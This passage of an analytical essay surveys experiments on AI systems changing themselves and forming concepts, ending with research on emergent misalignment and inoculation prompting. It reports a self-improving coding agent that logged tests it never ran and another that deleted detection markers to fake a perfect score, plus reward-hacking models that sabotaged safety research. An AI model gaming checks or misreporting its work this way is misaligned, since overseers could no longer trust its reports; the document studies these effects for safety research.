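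### Repairing a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues also gave the 27-billion-weight model a broken copy of itself. They had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with random noise, after which the copy solved nothing. They told the model only that some values were corrupt.

The model's first edits, to the early layers, failed. It then calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight in each of a set of matrices. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than 162.3 in the others. After the model capped the extreme weights in that matrix and 19 others, the copy's accuracy on new problems rose from zero to 33.0 per cent, against 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model. The repair also raised accuracy across six sets of image problems from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent, against 84.3 per cent for the undamaged model, although the model had not used images in its tests.

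The model identified the right matrix but made 19 other changes as well. When the researchers applied only the change to that matrix, the copy reached 55.0 per cent, 22 points higher than with all 20 changes.

Fan and colleagues compare the model to a physician who falls ill and treats himself. This overstates the result, because the damage was to a copy, and the model that worked out the repair was intact throughout. The damage was also very large. Noise less than a third as strong left the copy working about as well as before, so the researchers could not test a repair at that level. Still, the copy recovered most of its ability to read pictures and problems although the model never saw the original values, and the concepts it recovered were ones it had before.

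### Smaller models that broke themselves

The same researchers gave the task to three smaller models in the same family. The smallest, with 2 billion weights, described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" and made no edits. Nine in ten of its attempts to run code failed.

The model with 4 billion weights tested its edits 17 times. In each test, the original version solved 40 to 50 per cent of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model still kept adding edits until it had changed 240 sets of weights, and withdrew them all only at the end. The model with 9 billion weights mostly added random noise to itself. It tested the results on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any harm. It submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy on new problems from 47.5 per cent to zero.

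These failures resemble those of the ignorant agent that Everitt and colleagues describe, which damages itself because it does not foresee what its edits will do. Fan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to rewrite itself emerges with scale. They may be right, but they report only one complete session of each kind for each smaller model, and all the models belong to one family.

Even a capable model may need someone to point out a fault before it fixes it. In *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?*, Urban (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models the weights of a small image classifier as text, with no tools. Rounding each weight to one of 15 values had cut the classifier's accuracy from 81.4 to 60.4 per cent. When Urban showed Claude Opus 5.5 the rounded network and told it about the drop, the model identified that errors add up within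 each group of nine weights. If all nine round up by 0.2 of a step, the group is off by 1.8 steps, and moving two of the weights down by one step reduces the error to 0.2. Opus 5.5 worked through 2,200 groups and raised accuracy to 77.95 per cent.

When Urban gave the AI system only the classifier's original weights and asked for a rounded version, it rounded them in the ordinary way, and the result scored 60.58 per cent. The system could repair the fault but did not look for it. A short program makes the same repair in milliseconds, and the classifier sorts pictures into the same ten classes before and after the repair.

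### Writing a network from nothing

Writing a network from scratch is a better test of whether an AI can deliberately put a concept into weights than editing one, because editing preserves most of what training put there. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write all 20,486 weights of a network that plays Breakout, in a single reply and without tools. Its three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307. A network that an earlier group had trained for 500 million steps scored 25, though other researchers have reached about 679 with better training settings.

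Astra wrote networks for a mirrored version of Breakout and an upside-down one, and they played as well as its network for the normal game. Neither version existed anywhere else, and the normal game's network scored almost nothing on them, so Astra had not memorised a Breakout network.

The written networks behave like ordinary programs. Astra's Breakout network predicts the column where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. Earlier models could write such a strategy in Python but, unlike Astra, could not turn it into weights. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but the networks it wrote scored about 31.

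That works only if the writer can state the strategy. Goworek and colleagues therefore asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it any pictures.

| Method | Digits recognised correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | about 10% |
| Network written by Astra, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparing each picture with the average picture of each digit | 82.0% |
| Network of the same design, trained on 60,000 pictures | 96.7% |

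Astra built detectors for strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and matched them against several hand-drawn versions of each digit. Its networks recognised most zeros and ones but only about a fifth of the nines. Astra had in effect defined each digit by a list of properties, following the older view of concepts. A trained network learns from thousands of overlapping examples, and nobody has written down everything it picks up. Many important concepts, such as deception, are surely more like a handwritten nine than the path of a ball, so an AI that wanted to install one in itself would do better to gather examples and train on them.

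### Training on self-written text

In SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT described in 2025, a language model reads new material and writes its own training examples from it, sometimes with settings for the training run. The researchers call this output a self-edit. Fan and colleagues point out that ordinary training still makes the change to the weights. Beforehand, a separate round of reinforcement learning rewards the model for self-edits that improve its later answers.

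In one test, the model read short encyclopaedia passages, wrote out their implications as "self-edits", trained on them, and then answered questions without seeing the passages. It got 47.0 per cent right, compared with 33.5 per cent when it trained on the passages alone. Training on each self-edit and testing the result took less than a minute. But when the researchers applied many self-edits in a row, the model gradually forgot the earlier passages.

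The passages gave the model new facts about kinds of things it already knew, so these were changes of belief. A second test came closer to conceptual change, because it used visual puzzles in which the model had to pick up a new rule for transforming patterns from a few examples and apply it to a new case. The model chose how to vary the examples and how to train on them. After it had learned to write good self-edits, 72.5 per cent of its attempts succeeded, up from 20 per cent before. But there were only eight test puzzles, and people had chosen ones that the model could plausibly solve and supplied the variations it could choose from.

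### An agent that rewrites its own code

A system can also change the program around its weights without changing the weights. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine. Ren and colleagues explain that it would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change raised its expected utility. Such proofs are rarely available for practical software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025, tests its changes instead of proving that they help.

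The system starts with one coding agent built around an existing language model. The agent reads the records of its own failures, proposes an improvement, and edits its code to produce a new version. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and archives it if it still works. It then picks another agent from the archive to modify, usually a high scorer but sometimes a weaker one, since a mediocre version may lead to a better one later.

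After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, up from 20.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started writing several solutions and choosing among them. The underlying language model stayed the same, so it worked more carefully but still classified code and errors using the same concepts.

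Some of the changes produced misleading results. One agent logged that its tests had passed when it had never run them, and later took the log as proof that its code worked. The researchers then asked the system to reduce such false reports, which they detected with special markers in the output. One version achieved a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions told it not to. The researchers could not have discovered this from the score alone, but the archive recorded every change.

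### Building the next model

Training a new model changes more than any of these methods. A network that starts from random weights has no concepts, and by the end of training it can tell whales from fish and phlogiston from oxygen. This usually takes months. Developers run the training and choose the data, but their existing models do a growing share of the work. Even in the three-day project at the Turing Institute, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote most of the code that Goworek and colleagues used to test those same two model families.

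A successor may score higher because it has new concepts or because it applies the old ones more reliably. Successors learn largely from the same human writing as their predecessors, which strongly favours familiar concepts. But this effect depends on the training data, which models now also help to produce.

### Compared with human learning

People can also pick up a new word in seconds, and they often use it better than models do. Park and colleagues cite brain-scan research that shows a further parallel with models. When people see pictures in a sequence that follows a hidden map, a similar map appears in and around the hippocampus. A model's advantage at this scale is mostly that it can read more text.

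Over a few hours, whether a person or an AI system changes faster depends on what is changing. A good tutor could probably break a student's habit of endless rechecking in an afternoon, and Qwen took about three hours to find an edit that partly fixed the same habit. But anyone can apply Qwen's edit to every running copy of the model at once, or undo it exactly. Lavoisier had to persuade chemists one at a time, and they couldn't return to their earlier state of mind to check whether the new chemistry had helped.

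AI systems have so far changed less deeply when they direct the change themselves. The encyclopaedia passages added rules and instances, the mildest changes on Thagard's scale, and the edits that helped Qwen finish its answers are not on the scale. None of these systems did anything like reclassifying water as a compound or moving humans into the animal branch. Most of the experiments measured scores, so a small conceptual change could have gone unnoticed. A large one would be surprising after a 5 per cent adjustment along one direction in one layer.

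Full training changes an AI more deeply than any learning changes an adult, and it takes months, while a child's learning takes years. The AI also has less control over full training than over any other method of changing it. An AI that ran its own training, chose its own data and judged the result without people would direct these deep changes itself. The Qwen sessions and the Darwin Gödel Machine each provide a small part of such a process.

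## Whether AI can form concepts that people cannot learn

An AI that ran its own training might end up with concepts that no person has. The claim that no person could ever learn those concepts is much stronger. An intermediate possibility is that people could learn them, but only slowly. When Lavoisier introduced his new concept of an element, hardly anyone else had it. Experts took years to adopt it, and children now learn it at school.

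### Limits of the human mind

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that humans may never be able to understand some truths. He called a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. A dog, for example, will never form the concept of an electron, however well it is trained. McGinn thought that humans are cognitively closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. People learn about consciousness through introspection and about the brain through observation, and neither method reveals both. He thought that concepts built from either source could never explain how the two are linked, although another kind of mind might find the link obvious.

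Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, reply that people extend their minds with tools and can keep combining these in new ways. An article in The Conversation gives the example of X-rays, which nobody can see but anyone can detect with the right film. Notation and other people's expertise extend a mind too. Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls a mystery permanent should have to show that no possible combination of such aids would bring people closer to solving it.

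Nobody can prove that a concept would stay beyond people whatever aids they had, because nobody can survey every possible aid. The lack of a proof does not show that there is no limit. Instruments help more obviously with detecting things than with understanding them. A dog that heard a Geiger counter click near uranium would be no closer to the concept of radioactivity. Notation is a better example of an aid to thought, since a schoolchild with pencil and paper can work through a long division that few adults could do in their heads.

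McGinn's definition applies to a mind with particular ways of forming concepts. An AI that could change how it forms concepts would still have limits at any given moment, but those limits could be different a year later.

### Learning a more powerful concept

In the 1970s the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept more powerful than those they already have. He thought that people learn a concept by guessing what it applies to and testing the guess. Suppose a child has to discover which cards in a pack earn a reward, and the answer is the red squares. To test that answer, the child must already be able to represent red, square and "both". On this view, learning can combine old concepts but never increase the range of things a mind can represent. Fodor concluded that people are born with all their basic concepts.

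The psychologist Susan Carey replied with a study of how children learn number, in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). Infants have a rough sense of quantity and can keep track of three or four objects at once, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. Two-year-olds often recite "one, two, three, four" as a kind of rhyme, but grab a handful when asked for three toys. Over many months they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Most then work out that each word in the list stands for one more object than the word before. Carey called this process bootstrapping. The child first learns a set of symbols in a fixed order and fills in their meanings later.

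Fodor objected that a child who notices this pattern must already be able to think "one more". Other critics pointed out that the first few number words fit many patterns, including one that starts again after twelve, like the hours on a clock, so something must already incline the child towards the right one. These objections show that bootstrapping needs some starting material, but not that the child had the concept of seven all along. Unlike a two-year-old, a five-year-old can recognise, reason about and plan with exactly seven things.

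Fodor's argument applies only to learning. He accepted that a person might gain a new concept in some other way, such as from a blow to the head. A self-modifying AI could cause that kind of change on purpose by adding to its own structure. Suppose a small network sorts animals by whether they have fins (x is 1 if so and 0 if not) and lungs (y is 1 if so and 0 if not). It should answer yes for animals with exactly one of the two, such as a cod or a dog, and no for a whale, which has both, or a jellyfish, which has neither. If the network can only calculate ax + by + c and answer yes when the total is above zero, no weights will work. A yes for both the cod and the dog requires a + c and b + c to be above zero, so their sum, a + b + 2c, must also be above zero. But a no for both the jellyfish and the whale requires c and a + b + c to be zero or less, so their sum, which is also a + b + 2c,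 cannot be above zero.

Two extra units solve the problem:

h₁ = f(x + y), h₂ = f(x + y − 1), answer = h₁ − 2h₂

where f replaces negative numbers with zero. The answer is 1 for the cod and the dog and 0 for the other two. No amount of training could have taught the smaller network this category, whereas the larger one can represent it.

Fodor might have replied that whoever added the units already had the category in mind. That is true of this example, but engineers often add units without deciding what they will represent, and training then determines what they represent. Such units are like the number words that a child recites before understanding them. An AI could also add units to itself without deciding what they will represent, so neither Fodor's argument nor McGinn's gives a reason to think that its concepts must stay within the range it started with.

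### Having a concept without using it

In *Possible Limits of Conceptual Engineering*, the philosopher Matti Eklund (2023) distinguishes the concepts there can be from the changes people can make to the concepts they have. A better concept may exist even if nobody can adopt it. He compares this to building artificial wings, where it is worth knowing the wings' faults before jumping off a roof, even if nobody can build better ones.

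Eklund also considers whether some concepts, such as truth, have no possible rivals. If members of a community kept asserting "not p" whenever p seemed reasonable to believe, he thinks it would be better to conclude that they meant something else by "not p" than that they aimed at something other than truth. This is close to Davidson's reasoning about alien conceptual schemes. If Eklund's argument is right, an AI might have very strange concepts of chess or chemistry, but it could not have a strange concept that played the role of truth. Eklund adds that the argument leaves open whether a thinker needs a concept with that role at all.

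Another philosopher, Thomas Hofweber, argues that people cannot rationally give up certain concepts. Suppose someone considers replacing "ought" with a rival that gives different verdicts in a few cases. By their present standard, the switch would sometimes lead them to do what they ought not to do, so they reject it. The realistic chess player in Everitt and colleagues' model refuses to edit its goals for a similar reason. Eklund replies that the person could learn the rival concept without adopting it. They could then argue for each concept in its own terms, which would end in a stalemate.

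His reply depends on the difference between having a concept and using it. A historian, for example, can understand phlogiston without using it to explain fire. Tests of whether people have learned an AI's concept often measure only whether they use it.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for machine concepts because AlphaZero reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without seeing human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that AlphaZero's activations still contained many human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the same program for concepts that people lack.

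AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They assumed that it preferred a line because that line contained more of something, and looked for a direction v in the activations that picked this out:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t steps into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the same list for a rejected line. The researchers reversed the inequality for concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece. They also favoured directions with mostly zero entries, to keep each concept simple. To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, they used positions where a stronger and a weaker version disagreed about the best move.

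This produced a great many candidates, most of them of no use for teaching people something new. The researchers filtered them in two stages:

- Teachability: they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20 per cent of the time in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
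- Novelty: they recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than the patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed the filtering. The novelty test is indirect, because players may know an idea that rarely appears in human games and avoid it.

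Four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the study's 2023 preprint, thanks them by name. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

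| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent after studying AlphaZero's lines. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and note that the puzzles varied in difficulty. The players may also have just learned to look for surprising moves. The results cannot rule this out, because no comparison group tried the second set of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's lines.

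In a puzzle from one of the more successful lessons, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a Black pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, which in one continuation made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the way AlphaZero combined such ideas seemed new. The researchers admit that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

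In a less successful case, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected its move in a similar position afterwards. AlphaZero had advanced a pawn to gain space, and the player worried that the opponent would keep an advantage in material. Schut and colleagues suggest that players rely on rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, which make some ideas seem irrelevant. AlphaZero had no such rules, and it had no reason to win quickly or to choose a position that a tired opponent might misplay.

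The preprint also reports that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played a different move. In Eklund's terms, they may have had the concept without employing it. If so, the scores understate what they learned.

The study gives fairly good evidence that AlphaZero had concepts that the world's best players lacked, and weaker evidence that the players could learn some of them from a few examples. It cannot show whether people could learn the concepts that the filters removed. The concepts that the players did learn seem to be new ways of combining and applying familiar ones, so they are not a counterexample to Fodor.

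### New words for a model's concepts

Chess players can learn a concept from puzzles because a position has a best move. In most subjects, people would need to talk about the concept to learn it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for machine concepts. They warn that if researchers find a pattern in a network that roughly tracks whether a text is positive or negative and call it "sentiment", they may assume that it matches the human concept everywhere. A new word would remind them that it may not. The argument assumes that people and machines conceptualise the world differently, so it isn't evidence that they do.

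*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in more detail. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. The researchers added a new word to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and trained only that word's numbers. Each training example contained a question, a request for the new kind of answer, and a suitable answer. Depending on the word, the answers were a single sentence long, flattering, or wrong.

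The new words moved the model, on average across seven kinds of answer, 92 per cent of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. The researchers then asked the model what the words meant, although nobody had trained it on any definitions. It defined the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

To check such descriptions, the researchers substituted them for the new word and measured whether Gemma behaved in the same way. Long descriptions moved its behaviour 83 per cent of the way on average, compared with only 25 per cent for the first synonym Gemma gave. A larger model had compiled each long description from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, and in at least one case it may have drawn on the style of those replies instead of their content.

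Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the new word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the typical reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model that had never encountered the new word, from 37 sentences to four. When asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because the models treat it as a request for brevity and people do not.

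This is a strange association, but people can learn it in a few seconds. The concept behind it, a short answer, is an ordinary human one that the researchers chose. They came closer to a machine concept when they trained a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the trained word, compared with 28 per cent with only a few examples in its prompt. People would struggle to judge this property by reading an answer, although they can define it in a sentence. The experiments therefore show that a model can put some of what it has learned into words, but they hardly test concepts that people lack.

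### A counterexample built from familiar parts

In July 2026 an AI system helped settle a well-known mathematical question, the Jacobian conjecture, which gave people a chance to see whether they could understand the answer. The conjecture concerns rules that turn n numbers into n other numbers using only addition and multiplication. It states that if such a rule never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place, and another rule of the same kind can undo it. Mathematicians test the condition on neighbouring points by calculating the Jacobian determinant, which must be a nonzero constant.

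Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on 20 July. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it by computer, and they report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. The rule turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

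(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is always −2, so it sends neighbouring points to different points. But it sends all three of the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand.

Checking the formula does not explain where it came from. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post that the mathematician published the next day, notes that it first looks like "a massive miracle". More than a thousand terms in the determinant have to cancel, and a formula of this size has far fewer coefficients to adjust. Tao then rebuilt the example from simpler parts:

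1. Take a linear polynomial L, which has one root, and a quadratic polynomial Q, which has two. Multiply them to get a cubic.
2. The cubic does not determine L and Q. If its roots are 1, 2 and 3, any one of them could have come from L, so three different pairs give the same cubic. (Multiplying L by a number and dividing Q by it also leaves the cubic unchanged, but an extra condition on L and Q removes this freedom.)
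3. Neighbouring pairs still give different cubics. The extra condition keeps L's root away from Q's roots, so a slight change cannot make them swap places.
4. Restrict the cubics to a suitable three-dimensional family. The pairs that produce them then turn out to form an ordinary three-dimensional space, which is what the conjecture requires.

Tao wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for the last step, though he could verify it by calculation. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen accounted for which terms appear in the formula but not for their coefficients, while Tao's construction produces both. The conjecture remains open for rules with only two numbers.

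Mathematicians have known about roots and the multiplication of polynomials for centuries, so understanding the counterexample required no new concept. It overturned a belief about existing ones. At least one exceptional mathematician understood most of it within a day, with some help from a chatbot in checking calculations. However, Tao's explanation is a reconstruction that helps people understand the result, and it does not show whether Fable found it by thinking about polynomials in the same way. One example is also weak evidence about AI mathematics in general, since a short formula is much easier to analyze than a long proof.

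### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test that does require deep conceptual change. The test is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Much of the material for general relativity was available in 1911. Einstein had published special relativity, and mathematicians had developed a geometry of curved spaces. Einstein still needed four more years and a good deal of mathematical help to complete the theory, which reclassified gravity from a force to a feature of the geometry of space and time. On Thagard's scale, this change is at least a reorganised hierarchy, far more radical than anything AI systems did in the self-editing experiments.

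The test would be hard to run fairly. A modern preface in a scanned book could reveal the answer, and so could a question such as "Might gravity be curvature?" Much less writing survives from before 1912 than today's models are trained on, so a system might also fail for lack of training data.

A success would show that an AI can make a major conceptual change without copying it from people, but not that it can form concepts people cannot learn, because people already have this one. Physics students now learn in about a year what took Einstein most of a decade to work out. If AI concepts are also easier to learn than to invent, people may be able to learn many that they would never have invented.

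### Slow to learn or out of reach

No experiment could prove that people will never learn a concept, because a failed lesson may only reflect poor teaching. The grandmaster who rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance, for instance, had seen only four examples of the idea.

Length is a more plausible obstacle than the kind of barrier McGinn described. Mathematicians usually define a new concept in terms of older ones, so a person could in principle follow the definitions back to notions they know. For concepts in general, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a description in existing words may always be possible, though it might be long and cumbersome. But a description of a billion words would take someone about 32 years to read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, and they would forget the beginning long before they finished.

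Working through the network's arithmetic would not teach a person the concept. Someone who spent ten seconds on each of the 17,253 weights in the Breakout network would need about two days to calculate one move. For a model with 100 billion weights, the same method would take more than 30,000 years for a single step. The person would then have an output, but could not use the concept to recognise anything or make a plan.

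People can also learn concepts from examples. Nobody has written a complete description of a handwritten nine, yet six-year-olds learn to read one. This works because people tend to generalise from examples in similar ways. AlphaZero's puzzles relied on the players generalising roughly as AlphaZero did. If an AI's sense of similarity were further from the human one, a person might study thousands of its examples without seeing what they had in common. The "lack" result is a mild case of this difference.

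People might also mistake a fault for a profound concept. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make. If an AI grouped some patients together for no reason that doctors could see, it might have discovered a disease or picked up a quirk of the hospital's records. Chess players can try an odd move and see who wins, but doctors might have to wait years to find out whether the grouping predicted anything.

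Even if nobody could learn a concept, people might still use it by treating the AI as an instrument, much as they use a Geiger counter to detect radiation they cannot feel. But physicists can test a Geiger counter on a sample they know from other evidence to be radioactive. If only the AI had the concept, people would have no such sample and could judge the AI's answers only by what happened when they relied on them.

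## What happens to values and oversight when an AI changes

After a change, an AI system can behave quite differently even if it keeps its concepts. Its behavior can also stay much the same while the monitors people use to check it stop working properly. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly in systems that people changed and occasionally in systems that changed themselves.

### Six models that rewrote their own instructions

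In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt. At every step it read the current version, drafted a new one and tested it in conversations with a copy of itself. It then either adopted a draft, leaving a note for its successor, or declared that it had finished.

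The models worked under three sets of instructions. One asked for a better version of the model, one asked for a happier version, and one gave no goal. Each model did three runs under each set, for a total of 54 runs. Each run was normally limited to 20 versions.

To test whether the edits in the "better version" runs had helped, Stroganov took questions the models had used in their own tests and generated fresh answers under the old and new prompts. The same model, running under the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each one. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two answers was reversed.

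| Model | Runs it declared finished, out of 9 | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Whether a run finished depended more on the model than on the instructions, although the instructions mattered for some models. GPT-5.1 finished all three runs without a goal and none of the happiness runs. The two Claude models rejected about 70 per cent of their own drafts, and GPT-4o rejected fewer than 4 per cent. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, but it still had not finished. At version 50 the model wrote of a "remarkable evolution", but it had kept the same eight sections and mostly swapped adjectives, such as "Pioneering"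 for "Innovative".

The new prompt won 18 of the 76 comparisons and lost 16. Even a model's first prompt beat no prompt in only 9 of 16 cases. Because each model judged its own answers, the test measures whether it could tell them apart, not whether they were better by an outside standard. The models wrote 631 notes on their tests and decisions but never considered in them that a single test conversation might have gone well by luck.

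The stated values changed less than the wording around them. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared as values in at least five of every model's nine runs, usually from the first version. Stroganov searched for words about domination, deception and seeking power in the 134 prompts that models wrote without a goal, and found none. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier version had contained. Sonnet cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." When the task was to become happier, most models stopped mentioning users. In the improvement runs, 99 per cent of prompts named a user, compared with 31 per cent in the happiness runs.

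These findings cover only the wording of the prompts, because Stroganov did not test how the models would behave. A model can lie under a prompt that praises honesty, or keep helping people after the word "helpful" is gone from its prompt. The weights also stayed the same, so the training that gave each model its values also shaped every new version of its prompt. In all five models that Stroganov could check, the final prompts were closer to the values the model listed with no prompt than to the values other models listed. The experiment is a weak test of whether an AI would protect its goals, because the edits could not change the weights behind those goals.

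### Narrow training that changed conduct widely

Further training does change the weights, and it can alter far more of a model's behavior than anyone intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

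Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that the code no longer implied bad intentions because the request explained it.

Anthropic reported a similar result in 2025 for reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing it. Models that learned to cheat on coding tests during reinforcement learning also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When the training prompt presented the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but mostly did not develop the other behaviours. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

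Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests that it could pass with tricks such as ending the program before any test ran. After learning to cheat, the model scored higher on several measures of misalignment. In one, an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat under a prompt describing cheating as aligned behaviour scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. However, they also cite an outside replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

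### Whether classification explains the difference

One explanation is that the model learns about the kind of act it is performing as well as the act itself. If it classifies ending a program early as cheating, a reward for doing so may also strengthen other things that cheaters do. This is less likely if it classifies the act as a permitted exercise. On this view, an AI's concepts influence which values it acquires, so a system that changed what it counts as cheating or as permitted could learn different values from the same rewards.

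The prompt classifies this act as not cheating, which is among the mildest changes on Thagard's scale, and leaves the concept of cheating itself unchanged. So the result would show that concepts affect what a model learns from training, not that training had altered a concept.

A rival explanation is that the prompt leaves the model with less to learn. Let p₀ be the chance that the model cheats under an ordinary prompt, pₛ the chance under a prompt that invites cheating, and q the chance that training is aiming for. A derivation in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) implies that the push towards cheating is proportional to

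log(q / p₀) without the inviting prompt, and log(q / pₛ) with it

Suppose that q is 1, p₀ is 1 per cent and pₛ is 50 per cent. The push then falls by about 85 per cent, from 4.6 to 0.7, so training changes the model's general character much less. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) supports this account and adds that prompts work only if their meaning fits the behaviour. The model has to understand what the prompt asks for, but it need not regard the behaviour as acceptable.

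In support of this rival account, Dubiński and colleagues report that the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also reduced the spread of misalignment from insecure code. Since that prompt presents the behaviour as evil, permission cannot be the whole explanation. The classification account could still hold in a weaker form, in which the prompt only has to supply some reason for the act other than the model's usual character.

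The model may also tie the behaviour to the training prompt. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with even an arbitrary fixed prompt can keep a learned trait from appearing once the prompt is gone. The model would then still have the trait, and a similar prompt could bring it out. When Dubiński and colleagues retested the "legitimate purpose" training on GPT-4.1, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. With the same note, the figure for GPT-4o was 0.3 per cent.

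Some of these triggers depend on wording more than meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to answer as Adolf Hitler would, with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. Some of the trained models also returned to the persona when told never to adopt unexpected characters. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the context in which bad behaviour was expected. Models often still gave misaligned answers when the sentence containing the word was negated or the word was replaced with English synonyms, although the effect varied widely between training runs. A model that had learned the concept "permitted here" should have responded to the negation.

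Jose and Stastny tested the classification account more directly by trying to change the model's opinion of reward hacking before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix weaknesses. The model then praised reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55 across runs) than those of cheating models that had not been trained on the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

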